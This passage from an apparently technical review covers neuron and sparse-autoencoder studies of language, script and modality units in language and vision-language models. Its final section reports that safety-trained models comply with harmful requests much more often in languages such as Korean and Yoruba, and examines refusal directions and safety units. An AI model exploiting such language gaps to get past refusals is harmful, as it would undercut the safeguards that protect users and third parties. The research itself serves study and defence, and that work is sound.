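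They used Pan and colleagues' score to find the most important neurons for the same fact under three conditions: a question that names the person or object, a picture with a question that does not, and a picture with a question that does. In InstructBLIP, the top 1,000 neurons for the text-only question and for the picture without the name overlapped by 0.022. The overlap expected by chance is about 0.003 if the neurons were spread evenly, so the two conditions probably share some neurons, but not many. The two conditions with a picture overlapped by about 0.93.

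Fu and colleagues conclude that the model keeps its knowledge of one entity in separate pathways for text and images. But in their results, adding the name to a question with a picture hardly changed which neurons were important, so the presence of any picture may matter more than how the model identifies the person. Adding an unrelated picture to the text-only question would test this. If the important neurons then resembled those for the question with the person's photograph, the separation would come from having image tokens in the sequence rather than from where the fact is stored.

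Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a large overlap, but between two models. In *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, they compared a text-only mathematics model with an assistant from the same family, Qwen2.5. Of the 6,312 units that mattered for mathematical reasoning in at least one model, 4,703 (74.5%) mattered in both. Disabling the shared units lowered the assistant's score on a visual mathematics test to zero, and disabling random units lowered it less.

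These units are rows and columns of weight matrices, mostly in the attention blocks, and few are feed-forward neurons. The selection rule also shares PLND's weakness, since it can include units that are necessary for everything the model does. The assistant's inputs contained the text of each problem and a written solution as well as a picture, so the overlap may come largely from processing that text.

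A direct test would be to find individual neurons that respond to a concept in both sound and text, then steer and ablate them in each. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) found no earlier study of audio-language models that had both steered and ablated such neurons.

### Visual, text, multimodal and unknown neurons

In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues looked at activations on both kinds of token. They ran 23,000 pictures with detailed descriptions through LLaVA 1.5 and kept the 50 samples that most activated each of its 352,256 neurons. They set negative activations to 0 and rescaled the rest so that each neuron's maximum was 10.

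A sample counts as activating a neuron visually if the neuron's activation exceeds 2 on more than four image tokens, and textually if it exceeds 3 on more than two text tokens. The sample is classed as visual if it meets only the first condition, text if only the second, multimodal if both, and unknown if neither. The table gives the share of neurons for which more than 80% of the 50 samples were of one type.

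| Model | Visual | Text | Multimodal | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 5.4% | 14.2% | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| InternVL 2.5 8B | 8.6% | 5.6% | 3.5% | 12.8% |

About 69% of the neurons in both models have no clear type. Visual and text neurons are most common in the early and middle layers, and multimodal neurons in the later ones.

Removing unknown neurons harms the model, although the paper suggests they may be redundant. LLaVA's accuracy on questions about pictures fell from 65.6% to 58.9% without the 14.6% of neurons most likely to be unknown, and to 54.3% without the same number of random neurons. Some unknown neurons may simply be very selective. For example, a neuron that fires only on the word "zebra" in a description has too few active text tokens to count as a text neuron.

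According to the paper, multimodal neurons respond to matching concepts in images and text in most cases. One responds to pictures of doughnuts and to the word "doughnuts", and another to pictures of running zebras and to verbs such as "walking" and "running". The paper does not report how often the concepts fail to match.

Its test of automatic explanations doesn't supply one. GPT-4o described what each neuron responds to, then used the description to predict the neuron's activations on text. An image-segmentation model used the same description to predict activations on images. For multimodal neurons, the predictions had an average correlation of only 0.235 with the real activations, but text neurons scored about the same (0.240). The low correlation is therefore better evidence of poor explanations than of neurons responding to different concepts in text and images.

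The samples also make exceptions hard to find, because every text describes the picture next to it. Suppose a neuron responds to photographs of dogs and to the word "invoice". Hardly any sample contains both, so the neuron would have visual samples and text samples but no multimodal ones, and the method would not classify it as multimodal. Even the text responses may partly come from the picture, because attention carries information from image tokens to the words that follow them. To find exceptions, one would have to collect the pictures and the texts that activate each neuron most strongly, running the texts without pictures, and compare the two lists.

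### LAPE applied to kinds of pictures

In *MMNeuron*, Huo, Yan and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that respond mainly to one kind of picture, rather than to images or text in general. They applied LAPE's entropy formula to five visual domains instead of languages and kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy. The table gives the number of neurons per domain in each assistant's language model, and the assistant's score on questions from that domain before and after the researchers deactivated those neurons.

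| Domain | LLaVA-NeXT neurons | Score | InstructBLIP neurons | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes | 683 | 74.9 → 75.7 | 410 | 66.1 → 67.1 |
| Medicine | 915 | 34.4 → 34.5 | 774 | 28.1 → 32.6 |
| Driving | 1,536 | 20.6 → 24.2 | 1,567 | 20.6 → 24.2 |
| Aerial and satellite images | 2,120 | 42.5 → 41.0 | 1,419 | 34.7 → 35.5 |
| Documents | 423 | 59.2 → 59.0 | 556 | 24.0 → 24.4 |

Scores rose in eight of the ten cases. The largest drop in the study, from 42.5 to 38.5, came from deactivating the neurons for aerial and satellite images in all parts of LLaVA-NeXT, including its vision encoder. Each set was tested only on its own domain, so the experiment can show at most that the neurons are associated with a domain, not that they are specific to it.

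Huo and colleagues argue that the assistants make too little use of what these neurons encode, because deactivating them changes the final hidden states a lot but the answers only a little. In LLaVA-NeXT, however, the large change comes from deactivating neurons in the vision encoder. Deactivating the language model's neurons changed the final hidden states by 0.1% or less, so one would expect little effect on the answers.

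The driving scores look unreliable. Deactivating neurons in LLaVA-NeXT's projector raised its driving score from 20.6 to 24.2, although the reported change in hidden states was 0.0%. Each assistant's driving score was also the same before and after the intervention on its language model. Random variation in the evaluation or a copying error seems more likely than a real benefit from deactivating driving neurons.

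The domains differ in their text as well as their pictures because each comes from a different collection of questions, and the driving questions include several images at once. A neuron that responds to the wording of medical questions could therefore be mistaken for one that recognizes scans. Asking the same question about pictures from all five domains would remove the difference in wording.

### Neurons for a modality, or for everything

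In *MINER*, Huang, Huo and colleagues (2024) selected neurons for whole modalities in Qwen2-VL (text, images and video) and Qwen2-Audio (text and sound). They treated separators and other special tokens as a separate modality. For each neuron and modality, they combined five measures: how often the neuron is active, its average activation, its maximum activation, and two averages weighted by attention. They then zeroed about 2% of the neurons.

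Zeroing the selected neurons lowered Qwen2-VL's average score over four tests from 0.56 to 0.24, and Qwen2-Audio's over three tests from 0.69 to 0.31. These were the lowest scores among all the combinations of datasets used to select neurons. With neurons selected on all the datasets together, the scores were 0.46 and 0.41. Zeroing 2% of neurons at random had no effect.

Here too, the selected neurons can include ones that matter for everything, and the audio results suggest that many did. Zeroing neurons selected on speech recordings lowered Qwen2-Audio's accuracy on MMLU, a text-only test of knowledge, from 0.40 to 0.01, while its score for recognizing spoken words fell only from 0.94 to 0.85. MMLU questions have four options, so an accuracy of 0.01 is far below guessing and suggests that the model had stopped giving valid answers.

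The outcome also depends heavily on how one combines the measures. Ablating neurons selected by how often they are active left one test score at 0.88 or 0.89, compared with 0.90 after random ablation. Selecting them by a combination of average and maximum activation, with no fixed quota per layer or modality, lowered the score to 0.17. Huang and colleagues conclude that frequency is a poor measure of importance. A neuron can also have a very high maximum because it is necessary for processing any input, and ablating it would then do great damage without showing anything about modality.

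### Five neurons that stop an assistant from writing

Zeroing very few neurons of this kind may be enough to disable a model. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026; first released December 2025) ranked neurons in two assistants while the assistants described pictures from ten categories, such as dogs, sofas and trains. It then zeroed neurons, starting with the highest-ranked, until the output broke down.

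Zeroing five neurons in the language model of LLaVA 1.5 was enough. On pictures of dogs, perplexity rose from 2.2 to about 8,800. The same five neurons had this effect in every category, and three are in the second of the model's 32 layers and two in the second-to-last. Zeroing other neurons at random had a negligible effect. (The study's smaller figure of four refers to coordinates of the feed-forward block's output, which are not neurons.)

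The collapse also occurs when the input is only text, so these neurons are not specific to vision. When the researchers damage the visual parts instead, the assistant still writes fluently, but its descriptions no longer fit the picture. The table shows how much they had to zero in each part.

| Part | LLaVA 1.5 | InstructBLIP | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 5 neurons | 1,200–10,600 neurons | No meaningful text |
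| Projector or Q-Former | 61–97% | 0.3–1.6% | Text unrelated to the picture |
| Vision encoder | 17–30% | 8–26% | Text unrelated to the picture |

Lu and colleagues conclude that the language model is the most vulnerable part of both assistants. This is clear for LLaVA, but in InstructBLIP the language-model neurons make up 0.3% to 3.0% of the total, about the same share as in the Q-Former.

The difference between five neurons and thousands may be partly due to how the neurons were ranked. The researchers ranked LLaVA's neurons by activation alone and InstructBLIP's by activation multiplied by the gradient. They acknowledge that their search may not find the smallest possible set, so InstructBLIP might also collapse after losing a few neurons that they ranked low.

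The result affects how to interpret any large performance drop after an ablation in an assistant. Two percent of a 7-billion-parameter model's neurons is several thousand, and a set that size could include a few on which all output depends. MINER studied different models, so it is unknown whether this happened there. It would help to measure the assistant's perplexity on plain text after the ablation, and to zero the neurons only at image tokens.

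### Why image and text tokens are hard to compare

Image tokens usually outnumber text tokens, which can make a neuron that responds equally to both look visual. In the typology study, a picture has 576 tokens and a description roughly 100. A neuron that is highly active on a random 1% of both would pass the visual test (more than four tokens) on about 68% of samples and the text test (more than two) on only about 8%. LLaVA still had more text neurons than visual ones, so this bias doesn't determine the result, but it may change the proportions.

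Maximum activations have the same problem. If a neuron's values follow the same normal distribution on both kinds of token, the highest of 576 values is on average about 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.5 for the highest of 100. Averaging within each modality, as MINER does for some of its measures, corrects for the number of tokens.

Image tokens also have longer vectors than text tokens. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, measured the length of token vectors as they enter the language model. Image tokens averaged about 40 in LLaVA 1.5 and 57 in Qwen2.5-VL, while text tokens averaged about 1 in both. Two other assistants had a smaller gap, averaging about 5 for image tokens and 0.8 for text tokens. *LatentLens* (2026) found that image vectors were longer than text vectors in all the models it tested, often by a factor of 10 to 100.

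The model rescales each vector before it enters a block, so an image vector 40 times longer than a text vector doesn't produce activations 40 times larger. The difference in length matters when the model adds the block's output to the original vector. If the output has length 1 and is at right angles to the original vector, it turns a text vector of length 1 by 45 degrees and an image vector of length 40 by 1.4 degrees. A neuron with the same activation on both tokens can therefore turn the text vector much more than the image vector. Li and colleagues confirmed that image tokens change direction more slowly from layer to layer.

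The same layer may also be an early stage of processing for text and a late one for images. *Process then Retrieve* (2026) found that image tokens enter the language model already organized by meaning, since the vision encoder has processed them, while text tokens acquire meaning gradually. This need not contradict Schwettmann and colleagues' finding that projected patches resemble no relevant words, because image tokens can be organized by meaning among themselves without being near the corresponding words. The difference may also reflect their encoder, BEIT, which was trained without text, unlike the encoders in most assistants.

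Finally, a neuron that responds to a token's position can be mistaken for one that responds to its modality. Assistants usually receive the picture in a fixed place, often before the question, so a neuron that responds most to early tokens would look visual. Pan and colleagues' shuffling test doesn't rule this out, because it moved patches only within the picture's part of the sequence. Putting the same text before the picture in some samples and after it in others would separate the two effects.

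One could also hold the content constant by presenting the same sentence as text and as a picture of the printed words. A neuron that responds to the meaning should be active on both. A neuron that responds to the picture but not the text, and also responds to pictures without words, is more likely to be detecting image tokens regardless of their content.

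## Sparse autoencoder features compared with neurons

Many neurons respond to more than one language, script or modality. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features offer another way to divide up a layer's activations, and they might separate inputs that activate the same neuron, such as Korean text and web requests. Researchers have tested whether these features are more specific than neurons, but it is harder to tell whether a given feature reflects the model or is only an artifact of the autoencoder.

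### How an autoencoder separates a mixture

The encoder turns the activations a on one token into a list of feature strengths:

f = ReLU(W(a − b) + c)

Here W has one row per feature, b and c are learned constants, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The decoder rebuilds the activations as the sum introduced earlier, â = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each direction d has length 1.

Training minimizes the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the strengths:

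loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

A larger λ leaves fewer features active. The directions need a fixed length because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

The penalty also weakens features that should be active, so many newer SAEs use a different sparsity rule. TopK SAEs keep the k largest strengths and set the rest to zero. JumpReLU SAEs set strengths below a learned threshold to zero and leave the rest unchanged.

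A sparse autoencoder can separate three languages in a layer with only two neurons. In an invented example, Arabic text gives the activations (1, 0), Korean text (0.71, 0.71) and Russian text (0, 1). The first neuron is active on Arabic and Korean and the second on Korean and Russian, so neither is specific to one language. The encoder can measure how far a token's activations point in each language's direction. For an Arabic token, this gives 1 for Arabic, 0.71 for Korean and 0 for Russian. Subtracting 0.71 from each leaves only Arabic above zero, and larger weights in W restore its strength to 1. The same settings work for Korean and Russian tokens.

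The method fails if several features are active together, which seldom happens with languages. For example, a token that was both Arabic and Russian would give (1, 1), which points in the Korean direction, so Korean would come out strongest.

### The Arabic-script feature and its closest neuron

Bricken and colleagues checked whether their feature for Arabic script matched any single neuron. Over about 40 million tokens, the neuron most correlated with the feature was one that responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and Arabic script made up only a small fraction of the text that activated it. The researchers also looked at the 20 strongest examples for every neuron in the layer. Arabic script appeared in just one example, for one neuron, and 18 of that neuron's other examples were in English. The feature's direction combines many neurons, 27 of them with weights of magnitude 0.1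 or more, and the three largest of these weights are negative.

The feature does not respond only to Arabic script either. Arabic script accounted for 98% of the tokens on which its activation exceeded 5, but only 25% of those on which it was barely active. When the tokenizer splits an Arabic letter into two tokens, the feature usually responds only to the second, and another feature responds to the first. A third feature responds to the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. The SAE spreads Arabic script over several features, as a model might spread it over several neurons, but each feature responds to a much narrower range of text than the closest neuron.

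Setting the Arabic-script feature to zero made the model worse at predicting tokens in that script, so the model uses the feature. The feature also responds to Persian and Urdu, so it tracks the script rather than the Arabic language. Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer model and chose this feature partly because script is easy to check.

### Removing two features per language

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for language-specific features in Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They used 100 sentences translated into ten languages and scored each feature by its average strength in one language minus its average in the other nine. For most languages, one feature in a layer scored far above the rest.

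This score favours features with large values. A feature that averages 50 on French and 30 elsewhere scores 20, while one that averages 10 on French and 0 elsewhere scores 10, although it is much more specific to French.

To test the two highest-scoring features for each language, Deng and colleagues removed their directions from the residual stream:

x′ = x − (x · d)d

In all three models, this raised the loss much more in the target language than in the others, though the size of the increase depended strongly on the layer. LAPE, by comparison, usually assigns hundreds of neurons to a language in the same Llama model. The two counts measure different things, because a direction in the residual stream combines contributions from many neurons and attention heads, and the formula removes everything along it, including parts of other features.

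Some features are also shared between languages. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish, which explains why removing the French features made the model noticeably worse at Spanish in some layers. Removing both French features sometimes raised the French loss by more than the sum of the increases from removing each alone, as expected if each can partly compensate for the other. For Spanish and Japanese, the combined effect was roughly the sum of the separate effects.

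Deng and colleagues then tested the features on mixed-language text. They used GPT-4o to write five sentences per language, each ending in a noun, and replaced the noun with its translation, as in an English sentence about a museum that ends in "galería". French and Korean nouns activated the Spanish feature more after a Spanish sentence than on their own, especially in deeper layers, and the increase was larger for French nouns. The feature for the noun's own language activated less strongly.

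A feature that only detected Spanish tokens or Latin letters would not respond more to a Korean noun when a Spanish sentence comes before it. Script therefore can't fully explain these features, although it strongly affects which features a LAPE-style selection picks. The Spanish feature might represent the language of the surrounding text or the language the model is about to write. Ending a Spanish sentence with an instruction to continue in Korean could help distinguish the two.

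### SAE features and neurons in the same model

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* provides the closest comparison, selecting both neurons and features in Llama 3.2 1B. Its method, SAE-LAPE, adapts LAPE to features, which are active far less often than neurons. The usual threshold, the 95th percentile of activation rates, is only 0.0007 for these features and excludes almost nothing.

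SAE-LAPE keeps a feature if, in some language, it is active on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of texts, and if its activation rate in every other language is less than half its highest rate. Of about 2.1 million features, 540 met these conditions for one of 15 languages, compared with the roughly 1,300 neurons that LAPE usually selects in this model.

To suppress a language, the researchers scaled each selected unit's output direction by a fraction of the unit's maximum activation and subtracted the result at every token. The table shows the rise in perplexity for a fraction of 10%, with the target language before the slash and the average of the other 14 languages after it.

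| Language suppressed | SAE features | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| German | 2.1 / 0.8 | 1.8 / 0.8 |
| French | 2.5 / 1.7 | 1.6 / 2.3 |
| Italian | 65.2 / 1.5 | 1.8 / 0.9 |
| Spanish | 18.5 / 1.5 | 1.7 / 0.8 |
| Portuguese | 484.0 / 4.9 | 4.0 / 0.9 |
| Hindi | 20.8 / 11.3 | 0.5 / 5.8 |

The features are more selective in every row, and the difference is very large for Italian, Spanish and Portuguese. But the same fraction doesn't produce an equally strong intervention for features and neurons, and a stronger intervention may change the ratio as well as the damage. Features and neurons did about the same damage to the target language only for German, where they were almost equally selective. Adjusting the fraction until the damage matched in every language would make the comparison fairer.

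This intervention also subtracts the same amount whether or not a unit is active, so unlike an ablation, it pushes the model away from a language instead of only removing what the unit contributes. Adding the Italian features instead of subtracting them raised perplexity by 202 in French and 114 in Spanish, while adding the Italian neurons raised it by less than 2 in both.

The features looked much less selective on a two-choice test of what pronouns refer to. With a fraction of 20%, suppressing the Japanese features lowered *English* accuracy from 81% to 52%, about the level of guessing. Suppressing the Portuguese features had the same effect. Suppressing the French features hardly affected any language, including French. Most of these losses disappeared when the researchers did not suppress features in the first three and last two layers. The paper has no matching results for neurons, so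 it does not show which kind of unit is safer to suppress.

### Identifying a language by counting features

If units are specific to languages, counting the active ones should reveal the language of a text. The paper counted how many times each language's units were active over all tokens and layers, then chose the language with the highest count. It tested this method on short Wikipedia texts from WiLI-2018 and compared the results with fastText's. In each cell, the first number is accuracy on all 15 languages and the second is accuracy without the English texts.

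| Model | SAE features | Neurons | fastText |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 92.4% / 98.3% | 89.8% / 96.1% | 98.3% / 98.1% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 91.7% / 98.2% | 92.2% / 98.1% | 98.3% / 98.1% |

English accounts for most of the errors. In the larger model, SAE features identified none of the English texts correctly, and the number of false positives for Turkish implies that at least 85% of the English texts were labelled Turkish. English has the fewest features of the 15 languages, and a plain count favours languages with more features. Neurons also did poorly on English, correctly identifying 2% of the texts in the smaller model and 10% in the larger one.

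When English is excluded, features match fastText in Gemma 2 9B and come close to it in Llama 3.2 1B. Neurons also match fastText in Gemma 2 9B but do poorly in Llama 3.2 1B. The advantage of features over neurons therefore depends on the model, and it nearly disappears in Gemma 2 9B.

The count can also give the wrong language for mixed text. In Llama, the method classified a German sentence about the chess player Olga Girya as Russian. The sentence contains her name in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and the selected features included 26 for Russian but only 13 for German.

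### Features that still mix

Some of the 540 features also respond to languages other than the one they are labeled with. A "Japanese" feature responds strongly to parts of Bulgarian words, and a "Turkish" one responds more strongly to verb endings in Romance languages than to Turkish. SAE-LAPE uses only how often a feature is active, so a feature can qualify as Turkish even if its strongest activations are on other languages.

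The descriptions of some features are also too narrow. SAE-LAPE only selects features that are active in at least 98% of a language's texts, but the paper describes a Thai feature for the word "Thailand", a Hindi feature for "Pakistan" and Korean features for King Sejong, who introduced the Korean alphabet. Few of those texts can be about Pakistan or King Sejong. A language model wrote the descriptions from the 40 strongest examples for each feature, so they leave out most of what activates the feature. These features are therefore not good evidence for units that encode a concept in one language.

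### Steering with a single feature

In *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) changed the output language of Gemma 2 9B by adjusting one feature in one layer. They averaged each feature's strength over 1,000 English sentences and over their translations, and selected the features with the largest differences between the two averages. While the model continued an English prompt, they added this difference to the feature's strength. For comparison, they told the instruction-tuned version of the model to write in the target language.

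The table gives the share of 500 outputs that fastText assigned to the target language. It also gives the outputs' similarity to the prompt, measured with LaBSE, a model that compares meaning across languages.

| Language | In target language, steered / instructed | Similarity, steered / instructed |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 97.8% / 35.6% | 0.51 / 0.28 |
| Japanese | 93.8% / 59.8% | 0.44 / 0.44 |
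| Spanish | 88.8% / 78.6% | 0.46 / 0.60 |
| French | 85.2% / 62.6% | 0.40 / 0.48 |

Outputs in the wrong language received a similarity of zero, which lowers the averages for instructions. Dividing each average by the success rate gives the average similarity for outputs in the right language, which is 0.46 to 0.52 for steering and 0.74 to 0.78 for instructions. The instructed model may have scored higher because it sometimes translated the prompt instead of continuing it. Two ordinary English continuations of the same prompt had a similarity of 0.46, so steering doesn't seem to move the text off topic.

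The comparison is biased towards steering, because Chou and colleagues report the best feature they found but tried only one wording of the instruction. They changed a single feature, but doing so adds a vector that affects every coordinate of the residual stream. In *CLaS-Bench*, steering with SAE features scored about half as high as steering with LAPE neurons. One feature can therefore be enough to steer a model, but features are not generally better than neurons for steering.

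Steering worked best in layers 29 to 36 of 42. In layer 29, one attention head contributed more than any other to the features for all four languages, which means that much of the language signal there comes from attention rather than feed-forward neurons.

Features may be more useful for deciding when to steer. Deng and colleagues added the difference between two languages' average vectors only at tokens where features for the original language were active. They did this in three layers and compared it with ordinary steering in one layer, because ordinary steering got worse with more layers. Of 27 combinations of model and language, their method switched the language more often in 21 and caused a lower loss on other languages in 25.

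### One feature for a picture and a word

SAEs can also help test whether a model represents a concept in the same way in text and images. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. They had trained the SAE only on text, so its training did not reward it for linking the photographs to the words.

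An SAE trained on both images and text can still produce mixed features. Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, trained SAEs on image patches and text tokens from Qwen2.5-VL 7B. One feature for a park bench also responded to the grass around it. In layer 15, features averaged 0.87 for text but only 0.49 for images on a score of how consistent their inputs are.

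Some researchers suggest that a standard SAE treats each image patch separately and ignores which patches belong to the same object. To address this, they group patches that are close together and attend to each other, then add two penalties to the training loss.

- Group sparsity adds up the length of each feature's list of strengths. One feature with strength 1 on four patches costs √4 = 2, while four features with strength 1 on one patch each cost 4. This encourages one feature to cover a whole region.
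- Exclusive sparsity squares each feature's total strength. One feature with strength 1 in two regions costs 2² = 4, while a separate feature for each region costs 1 + 1 = 2. This discourages a feature from covering both the bench and the grass.

In layer 15, the overlap between features and meaningful image regions rose from 0.52 to 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some improvement was likely because training rewarded features for filling such regions. More notably, the features also became slightly more consistent on text, where the training penalties did not apply. In layer 5, the share of features with matching explanations for images and text rose by 4.3%.

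### Why one concept can become two features

SAEs trained on both modalities often split a concept into an image feature and a text feature. The obvious conclusion is that the model represents the picture and the word separately. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, offer a more specific explanation based on CLIP and three similar models. They assume that an image vector x and the vector y of its caption contain the same concepts with the same strengths, but along different directions:

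x = z₁p₁ + z₂p₂ + …

y = z₁q₁ + z₂q₂ + …

Here z₁ is the strength of the first concept, p₁ is its direction in images and q₁ is its direction in text.

To compare the directions, Lee and colleagues trained separate SAEs on image vectors and text vectors from captioned photographs. They matched features that tended to be active on a picture and its caption. Even the best-matched pairs usually pointed in clearly different directions. Because this matching could have been wrong, they also used human labels for 65 kinds of object and found the feature that best identified each one in each modality. The average cosine distance between the image and text features for the same object was 0.511, equivalent to an angle of about 61 degrees.

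A standard SAE has only one direction per feature. If a concept's image and text directions are 61 degrees apart, the best shared direction lies halfway between them and misses about 26% of the squared length of each. Two features can reconstruct both directions exactly, so the reconstruction loss favours splitting the concept whenever the dictionary has room. The sparsity rule doesn't prevent this split, because a picture activates one feature and a caption the other.

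Making the dictionary smaller doesn't necessarily lead an SAE to combine the picture and the word for a concept. Lee and colleagues show that an SAE with too few features merges the directions that lose the least when combined. If the image directions for dogs and wolves have a cosine of 0.8, merging them loses 10% of each, compared with the 26% lost by merging the picture and the word for a dog. The SAE would then combine dogs with wolves first.

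Earlier remedies added a term to the training loss that makes a picture and its caption activate the same features. Lee and colleagues argue that this worsens reconstruction, because one direction still has to represent both the image direction and the text direction. They instead train a separate SAE for each modality, which keeps the two directions separate, and then match image features to the corresponding text features. They report that this improves both reconstruction and searches for images by text.

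This also suggests another interpretation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature. An SAE trained only on text can represent a photograph only with features it learned from text. If the image direction for the bridge were 61 degrees from the text direction, a photograph could still activate the text feature at about half strength. An SAE trained on both text and images might instead learn a separate feature for photographs of the bridge. The same model could therefore appear to have one shared feature or two separate ones, depending on the SAE's training data.

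The model may not be the only source of the measured distances. An image feature for surfboards may also represent the sea, while a text feature for the word may not, and this difference would separate their directions. Random variation between SAEs would also separate them, but Lee and colleagues found that matched features from two image SAEs, or from two text SAEs, were closer than matched features from different modalities. They measured CLIP-style models, which produce one vector for a whole picture or caption, so the angles could be quite different inside a vision-language assistant.

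### What depends on the autoencoder

The autoencoder's training data also affects language features. English made up 74% of the data for the Llama 3.2 SAEs, and German, French, Spanish and Italian made up the rest. These five languages had fewer language-specific features than the other ten. The SAE-LAPE paper suggests that frequent languages receive many specialized features, each active too rarely to pass the 10% threshold. If so, the number of features found for a language depends on the autoencoder's training data as well as on the model.

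Dictionary size matters for a similar reason. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on the same layer, and a larger dictionary can divide a broad feature into several narrow ones. If a feature must be active in nearly every French text to count as French, a small dictionary might contain a French feature while a large one contains none.

The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting values. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs with 131,000 features that differed only in their random seed. In a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, the SAEs shared only about 30% of their features. Some features are much more stable. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model from a different seed and found a feature for Arabic script whose activations correlated at 0.91 with those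 of the matching feature in the first model. Features for whole languages or scripts may be among the stable ones, but the studies of Gemma and Llama described here each used existing SAEs and did not test this.

SAEs also reconstruct activations imperfectly, and even a small error can matter. Liao and colleagues' SAEs explain more than 99% of the variance in the activations. But in the earlier example of sentence vectors with a meaning part and a language part, the language part accounts for only 1% of the squared length, so an SAE could lose it entirely and still explain 99% of the variance. Testing whether the language can still be identified from the reconstructed activations would show whether this has happened.

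Interventions could help show whether a split between image and text features comes from the model or from the SAE. Suppose an SAE for a vision-language assistant has one feature for pictures of doughnuts and another for the word. If later layers treat both directions as the same concept, adding the image feature's direction while the assistant processes plain text should make it mention doughnuts. If only the text feature's direction has this effect, the model probably separates the two at that layer. Repeating the test with SAEs of several sizes and seeds would show whether the result depends on the particular SAE.

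## Safety and refusal units across languages

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, mostly in English, and the refusals carry over unevenly to other languages. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, gave three models 572 harmful prompts in English and 13 other languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of the prompts in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Gemma 2 9B was safer, but its rate still rose from 0.4% in English to 56.6% in Yoruba. (A classifier sorted the answers into refusals and compliance, so the Yoruba figures may include confused answers that would help nobody.)

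A model may have separate refusal units for each language, so that training in English leaves the others undeveloped. Developers would then need safety data in every language. Alternatively, the model may use the same units for all languages but activate them to different degrees, in which case strengthening those units might also protect languages without such data.

### One direction for many languages

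*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found that one direction in the residual stream largely controls whether a chat model refuses a request in English, although *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes that a single direction is enough. The direction is a difference between two averages:

r = average vector on harmful prompts − average vector on harmless prompts

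Wang and colleagues computed the refusal direction separately in different languages, using 128 prompts of each kind, and found that the directions were nearly parallel. When they added the English direction to one layer of Gemma 2 9B, compliance with harmful prompts fell to zero in most languages and from 58% to 28% in Yoruba. Directions from German and Thai worked about as well. They had first discarded harmful prompts that the model was not inclined to refuse, so the result mainly shows that refusals look alike across languages when they occur.

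Languages can share a refusal direction r and still differ in how often the model refuses. Suppose a model refuses when a prompt's component along r exceeds 5, and harmful prompts average 8 in English but 4 in Korean. Most harmful Korean prompts then fall below the threshold, and the model doesn't refuse them.

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, measured a difference of this kind in Sarvam-30B, a model for English and Indian languages. In layer 11 of 19, the English direction had a cosine of about 0.90 with the directions for Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. But the distance between the average harmful prompt and the average harmless prompt was 37.4 in English and 22 to 25 in the other languages.

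Wang and colleagues also attribute the uneven refusals to weaker separation between harmful and harmless prompts outside English, but their separation scores fit this explanation poorly. In Llama 3.1 8B, German scored lower than Yoruba (0.22 versus 0.32, with English at 0.50), yet the model refused almost everything in German and very little in Yoruba.

### How different neurons can produce the same direction

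Different sets of neurons can add up to the same direction. For example, refusal could be the direction (1, 0) in a residual stream with only two coordinates. If two neurons add (1, 2) and (1, −2) on English prompts, and two other neurons add (1, 1) and (1, −1) on Korean prompts, both pairs sum to (2, 0). The languages then share exactly the same refusal direction, although they have no neurons in common and no single neuron points in that direction.

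A shared direction therefore doesn't show that languages use the same neurons. One has to select the neurons in each language and compare them.

### How much the selected neurons overlap

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, concluded that each language has its own safety units. They applied PLND to harmful prompts and kept the units that passed its threshold on every prompt. They call these units neurons, although in Llama 2 7B Chat 77% of them were in the attention blocks. The overlap between English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese was typically below 30%, and they infer from this that safety does not transfer between languages.

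But each of these sets contains only about 0.5% of the units, so two random sets of that size would share about 0.5% of their members. An overlap of 20% would be 40 times that, although the overlap expected by chance would be higher if the units were concentrated in a few layers.

The selection rule may also understate how many units the languages share. Suppose every safety unit served both languages and passed the threshold on 99% of prompts, independently. With 100 prompts per language, a unit would pass on all the prompts in one language 37% of the time, so only 37% of the units selected for one language would also be selected for the other.

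Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Transfers Safety?*, emphasize the units that languages share. They treated rows and columns of attention matrices as units, selected the 3% with the most influence on harmful prompts, and removed those that were equally prominent on ordinary prompts. For Chinese, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Afrikaans and Nepali, they then kept only the units also selected for English. These shared sets contain less than 0.3% of all units. That figure alone is weak evidence about sharing, because two random selections of 3% would have 0.09% of all units in common. The shared set also differs for each language, so units selected for both Bengali and English may not be selected for Thai.

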